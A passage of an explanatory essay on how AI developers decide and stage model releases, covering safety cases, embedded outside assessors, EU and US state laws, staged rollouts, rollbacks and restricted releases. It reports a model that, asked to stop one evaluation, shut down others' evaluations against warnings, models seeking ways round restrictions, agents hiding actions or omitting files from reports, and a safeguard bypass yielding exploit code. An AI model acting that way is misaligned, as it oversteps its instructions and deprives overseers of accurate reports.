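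By 18 November, OpenAI had added safety cases to its process and acknowledged that they slow releases. Its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the resulting decisions but is not required to. Some of the technical claims are concrete enough to test. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the announcement, describes a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It also reports that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after the September incident.

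A safety case can still be wrong, especially when the people who write it want the system to pass. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for some 30 years. AI developers can make the same mistake if they assume a new system is safe because its predecessor has been in use, even for only three months.

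### What the embedded assessors may do

Somebody other than the author therefore has to check the argument. OpenAI took a step towards this in November 2026 by admitting four organisations, whose terms differ considerably. ITPro notes that OpenAI linked their work to the White House accord it had signed.

According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. They will see unreleased models, training data and records of flagged behaviour, and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but it can't ask them to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

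METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A longer visit planned for early 2027 would also cover how test results affect release decisions. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. Its work looks more like a contractor's than an auditor's, since OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for more than 5 billion dollars.

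The published terms don't give any assessor the power to stop a release. Mowshowitz says that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main job. The terms also give assessors less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired argue that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants.

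Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) similarly complains that OpenAI often approves the assessment teams' members and chooses which staff they can talk to. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) It also shows why time matters. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site and had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One researcher wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

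The new terms are still an improvement on earlier practice. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies decided which private information METR could disclose. Under the new terms, an assessor can at least tell readers that a cut has weakened the evidence, so they know where to be suspicious.

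### What the law requires before release

In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers of the most capable models must test them, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. Companies that signed the Code of Practice also send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model around the time of release, and they have lighter duties for "similarly safe or safer" models. These companies may release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable by criteria they set beforehand.

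A major update can require a developer to revisit that judgement. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* explains that OpenAI must revise its report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. For its most capable models, it must check at least every six months whether the report needs updating. The Commission doesn't approve models in advance, but it can later restrict a model or order a provider to withdraw it.

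California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to TensorFeed, it covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and places the heaviest duties on developers that earn over 500 million dollars a year. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new or substantially changed model, they must also publish a report summarising their catastrophic risk assessment and outside evaluators' role in it.

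This partly answers the complaint about rewriting rules. A developer can still change its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Breaking the published version is illegal, with a penalty of at most $1 million per violation. In the previous section's invented example, where a week's delay cost $20 million, the maximum fine for one violation would equal the cost of about eight hours' delay.

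California also sets a lower threshold for a catastrophe, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. An attack that killed 200 people would count there but fall below the level of harm for which OpenAI designed its Preparedness Framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets the Californian and European rules. In it, the company acknowledges that its own policy may define catastrophic risk differently.

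New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original bill would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law dropped the ban and follows California's disclosure-based approach. In 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, which Anthropic's chief executive groups with the New York and California laws as transparency legislation.

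The effect of these laws will depend on enforcement. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. But none of the three state laws requires developers to get permission before a release.

### Testing on the model of aviation

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* went further, proposing that a qualified third party be required to test every model above a threshold of training computation for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Amodei compares advanced AI to aircraft, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government licenses and inspects. The government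 could block or reverse a release if it found the risk unacceptable.

Amodei himself warns that regulators often know too little to weigh complicated costs and benefits. He adds that early rules may target the wrong danger, because a technology's effects are hard to foresee while it is still easy to control. For that reason, he supported only transparency laws until recently, but he now thinks the risks are clear enough to justify more. He also fears that officials could abuse the power to block releases for political ends, so he would limit that power to the four risks and add protections against arbitrary decisions.

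Regulatory review may also be too slow. Amodei notes that medicines typically spend seven to eight years in the regulatory process, which he wants to shorten. AI developers release new models every few months, so even a three-month review would take up much of a model's useful life. A regulator could review small updates more lightly, but it would need a way to identify them, and the GPT-4o update looked small to OpenAI.

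Aircraft software has a limit of one failure in a billion hours, but there is no scientific basis yet for an equivalent limit for AI agents. A regulator would therefore have to rely on judgement, much as OpenAI did with Astra, though without OpenAI's commercial interest in the decision.

Outside testers can become too close to the companies they inspect. The US aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, which Boeing had presented as a new version of an older aircraft. Two of the planes later crashed, killing 346 people. Amodei's private testers would also need protection from company pressure, especially if developers could choose and pay them.

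People also disagree about which models a law should cover. OpenAI wants mandatory national rules too, but wants a model's capability to determine whether they apply. A computation threshold is easy to apply because a developer knows how much computation it used before anyone tests the model, but it misses dangerous models trained with little computation. A capability threshold targets the danger directly, but someone has to test a model to find out whether the law's testing requirement applies to it.

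Either version would leave most release decisions to developers. A model that flatters its users or leaves obstacles out of its reports could pass all four of Amodei's tests, and the developer would still have to decide whether it was good enough to release.

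## Releasing to a few users first

A developer unsure whether a model is good enough can release it in stages, giving it to a small group first, watching what happens, and widening access if the evidence is good. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that the stages have no standard length, and that substantial research on a system's effects usually takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

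In an invented example, a model has a 5% chance of a hidden flaw that would cost 2 billion dollars, and each week's delay costs 20 million. Suppose the developer first gives the model to 1% of users for a week, which has a 60% chance of exposing the flaw if it exists, and that the loss from the flaw is proportional to the number of users. The week costs 19.8 million dollars, because 99% of users still have the old model, but it prevents an expected loss of 59.4 million. Delaying the whole release for another week of internal tests would cost almost the same, so staging is worthwhile only if real use reveals things those tests would not.

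OpenAI tried an early form of this with GPT-2, a text generator it announced in February 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI published the smallest of four versions first and held back the largest for nine months, fearing that people would use it for fake news and impersonation. It staged the release by model size rather than by number of users, since anyone could download a published version. In the meantime, outside researchers studied how extremists might misuse the model, and OpenAI watched online forums. It found people discussing misuse but no sign that they had the skill for it, though it couldn't rule out hidden work by governments or sophisticated criminals. Students elsewhere also replicated GPT-2, and one group published a similar model, so holding back the largest version gave less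 and less protection.

### What each group can reveal

Developers now mostly stage releases by who gets access. The stopping rules below are illustrative:

| Who has the model | What their use can reveal | What should stop the widening |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | Misbehaviour on long, real tasks | An agent exceeds its permission or hides what it did |
| Opt-in testers | Changes in tone, unplanned uses | Several testers feel the same unease, even if they can't name the fault |
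| A small random share of users | Failure rates compared with the old model's | A rate passes a limit set beforehand |
| Vetted customers | What experts can do with dangerous abilities | Someone gets round the safeguards or shares access |
| Everyone | The rarest faults and determined misuse | Serious harm that the developer can't quickly block, which calls for a rollback |

The order can change. A model that is good at hacking should go to vetted customers before any random share of the public.

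Developers usually release a model to their own employees first. Anthropic held its first 24-hour alignment review before letting staff widely use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with powerful hacking abilities. The review found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, so internal use went ahead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports a few dozen significant incidents during this use, nearly all with early versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a particular evaluation, and it shut down all similar evaluations that other staff were running, despite warnings to be careful.

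Anthropic partly blames the small test group for what the review missed. A small group gives the model less varied work, and the worst behaviour was rare. Attempts to get round restrictions, for example, appeared in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's responses, so testers who collected 1,000 responses would have had less than a 10% chance of seeing one. A small pilot with outside partners produced no reports of serious incidents either.

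Internal use has risks of its own. Anthropic admits that it didn't know how risky the early versions were when it gave them to staff. After similar surprises with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI restored limited internal access only after it had begun monitoring whole tasks and given users more control (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). Internal use also won't show how a model treats a lonely teenager, for example, because an AI company's employees give it mostly technical work.

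Volunteers bring more varied requests, but they tend to be enthusiasts, so their failure rate may not hold for other people. Choosing who gets the new model at random avoids this problem, and a large difference between the two groups' experience is then probably due to the model. Releasing to subscribers first makes the comparison less reliable, because paying users probably ask for different things than other users do. TechRadar's *OpenAI just launched GPT-6.2* reports that OpenAI released the model first to paying users of ChatGPT's Work mode and Codex, then brought one version to paying users' ordinary chats about a week later. This limited how many people a fault could reach.

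Vetted customers are few enough for a developer to warn them directly. Anthropic urged its partners not to use Mythos Preview where a reckless action could do harm that is hard to reverse. It couldn't expect a billion chatbot users to read and follow such advice.

### How many reports to expect

Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion users and the developer gives the new version to a random 1% of them, or 12 million people. If a failure strikes one in 100,000 of them during the trial, it will appear about 120 times. If one victim in twenty reports it, the developer should expect six reports. With $N$ users in the trial, a failure rate of $p$ and a reporting rate of $r$, the expected number is

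$$\lambda = N \times p \times r = 12{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} \times \frac{1}{20} = 6$$

and the chance of no reports at all is about $e^{-\lambda} = e^{-6}$, or 0.25%. A release to everyone would have struck 12,000 people over the same period. Even half as many trial users would give a 95% chance of at least one report.

Six reports help only if someone recognises what they have in common. If one user in 1,000 complains about something during the trial, those six reports will be scattered among 12,000 complaints, in different words and perhaps different languages. The developer needs a way to group similar complaints, and someone with the authority to stop expanding the release over a fault known to have harmed six people.

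### Harm that the reports miss

Some harm takes longer to appear than the trial lasts. A flattering chatbot might persuade people to give up a treatment, with effects that show months later. If only one case in twelve comes to light during the trial, the expected number of reports falls from 6 to 0.5, and the developer has about a 61% chance of receiving none.

Other victims don't report the failure because they never notice it, as when an agent leaves a file out of a forecast without telling the user. If one victim in 1,000 reports the failure instead of one in twenty, the chance of no reports rises to 89%.

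People also fail to report harm that they don't connect with the chatbot. Suppose that one user in 1,000 would have a mental health crisis during the trial whichever model they used. That is 12,000 people in the trial group. If the new model causes another 120 crises, the total rises by 1%, or about 1.1 standard deviations. A developer couldn't confidently distinguish this increase from chance, even if it could count every crisis.

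When an agent attacks a software project, its maintainers may not know which company's agent did it. The user may give the agent a thumbs-up because it finished the task. AI developers therefore have to monitor what their agents do and give outsiders a way to report them.

A larger trial can make matters worse if users like the fault, as they did with GPT-4o's flattery. Testing it on ten times as many users would have made their approval look more certain.

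Small trials are also a poor way to find deliberate misuse. If 50 criminal groups would misuse a model, a random 1% of users will include none of them about 60% of the time. If the developer vets trial users, the vetting is meant to exclude all 50. Until the model is widely available, developers have to rely on red teams to find this kind of misuse.

### Going back to the old model

In a rollback, the developer sends users' requests to the previous model again. This is fast only if the old model is still running and works with everything built around the new one. The developer should also decide in advance what will trigger a rollback and who can order it, including on weekends, since the trouble with GPT-4o became clear on a Sunday.

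Keeping old models available takes computing capacity. OpenAI plans to retire GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on 23 December 2026, and will generally retire models two generations back, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026). This policy leaves a predecessor to return to if a fault appears within weeks. It helps less if a fault takes a year to notice, or if users prefer the retired model, as did one who wrote on Reddit that GPT-5.6 was the last great writing model.

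A rollback may also be more dangerous than keeping the new model. Returning users from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-5.6 Sol would have brought back a model that looked for a way around restrictions more than three times as often in one of OpenAI's tests. A rollback also doesn't restore files that an agent has already deleted.

### Releasing the model but not all its abilities

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April 2026, reports a "striking leap" in scores on many benchmarks. This gain in ability led Anthropic to offer the model only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity, though its own policy didn't require the restriction. The company considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model yet, but also probably the one with the greatest alignment risk. It compared the model to an expert mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes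 clients to more dangerous places.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) accepts the case for giving the software industry time to prepare. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, contrasts Anthropic's restricted release with OpenAI's caution over GPT-2. OpenAI was cautious because it didn't know what its model might do, whereas Anthropic was specifically worried that attackers would gain previously unknown ways into every major operating system.

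Anthropic later extended access to about 150 more organisations. On 9 June, it released a public version, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology. Vetted partners got Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that the company was still dividing access this way in November, so the public now has the model but is still waiting for some of its abilities.

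OpenAI divided access to GPT-6 Astra in much the same way after giving it a Critical rating. A small group of testers got its advanced cyber features first, and defenders were to get wider access later. OpenAI also planned to adjust the safeguards over time, because it expected them to interrupt more legitimate work at launch than it ultimately wanted. If Astra's monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action before the task continues. For developers using the API, the task stops.

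Strict safeguards annoy users whose requests are harmless. Fortune (2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called Fable 5's safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". When the danger is a serious attack, starting too strict is still better than starting too loose, because a developer can loosen a filter later but can't undo an attack.

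Somebody also has to choose who gets early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board", partly so that outside auditors wouldn't fear losing access if they published unflattering results. In June 2026, the US government took on part of this role. McNeal (2026) reports in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the administration's request, and that its chief executive told staff that officials would approve access "customer by customer". The government is independent of the developer, but it has its own interests.

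### Why Fable 5 disappeared for 19 days

On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, three days after Fable 5's launch. Its other models stayed available. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July.

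According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of its security concern, so the fullest explanation is the company's own, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same code.

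It nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it instead, which in effect rolls back the model for that request.

Anthropic objected that one narrow bypass shouldn't be enough to recall a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. If its tests are right, the objection is strong, because attackers could already get this help elsewhere. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and a government that has just heard of a bypass can't be sure how serious it is. An agreed scale for severity would have helped, and Anthropic and its partners have since begun drafting one. It scores a bypass by how much ability it unlocks, for how many tasks, and how easily attackers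 could find and use it.

Two months of restricted access to Mythos Preview probably did little to test Fable 5's safeguards, because partners with permission to use the model for security work had no reason to look for ways around restrictions meant for the public. Red teams spent thousands of hours looking for them, but no limited group tries everything that the public will.

### Models that nobody can recall

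Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 because customers used it through a service the company controlled. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, then run their own copies and retrain them to remove refusals. If a fault harms 100 people a week, withdrawing a hosted model after two weeks limits the harm to about 200 people. If people keep using copies of an open-weight model for two years, the same fault will harm more than 10,000.

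In July 2025, OpenAI indefinitely delayed an open-weight model it had planned to release the following week, saying it needed to run more safety tests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," as quoted in The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* (2025). Aidan Clark, who led the project, called the model's capabilities "phenomenal" but said the bar for an open model was high. The delay was commercially risky because the Chinese company Moonshot AI had presented its rival model Kimi K2 only hours earlier. OpenAI released its model the following month.

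A developer can offer an open-weight model through its own servers first and publish the weights later. Stability AI tried this in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version came out. Developers of open-weight models therefore have to do more of their testing before release. They should also try retraining the model for harmful purposes, since other people will try it too.

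However, the permanence of an open-weight release benefits users. A business that had built its work around such a model could not have lost it overnight, the way Fable 5's customers lost theirs.

### Risks that early users did not choose

Even a small release can hurt people. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, warned in Fortune (2025) that gradual rollouts may expose the real world to harmful behaviour before developers have fully dealt with it. In the example with 12 million users, 120 people suffer a failure, without being asked first, so that the developer can learn about it.

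The usual reply is that a full release would have harmed 12,000 users. That is a good answer to someone who wants to release the model to everyone today, but not to a safety team that wants another month of testing, during which the new model would harm no users. To answer the safety team, the developer has to show that further tests were unlikely to find the fault, or that the old model was doing comparable harm in the meantime. It can't substitute early users for tests it could easily have run.

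Consent removes part of the objection. Medical researchers normally get people's consent before giving them an experimental treatment, and many large trials have an independent committee that can recommend stopping. A developer could ask for volunteers, give the new system to a random subset of them, and let them switch back at any time. The results might not hold for everyone else, but that limitation seems acceptable when an agent can delete files or spend money. For a chatbot whose likely faults only waste time, a clear notice and an easy way to switch back are probably enough.

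People outside the trial can't consent to it, even when only a few users have the model. Safeguards against harm to them therefore need to be in place before the first employee uses the model.
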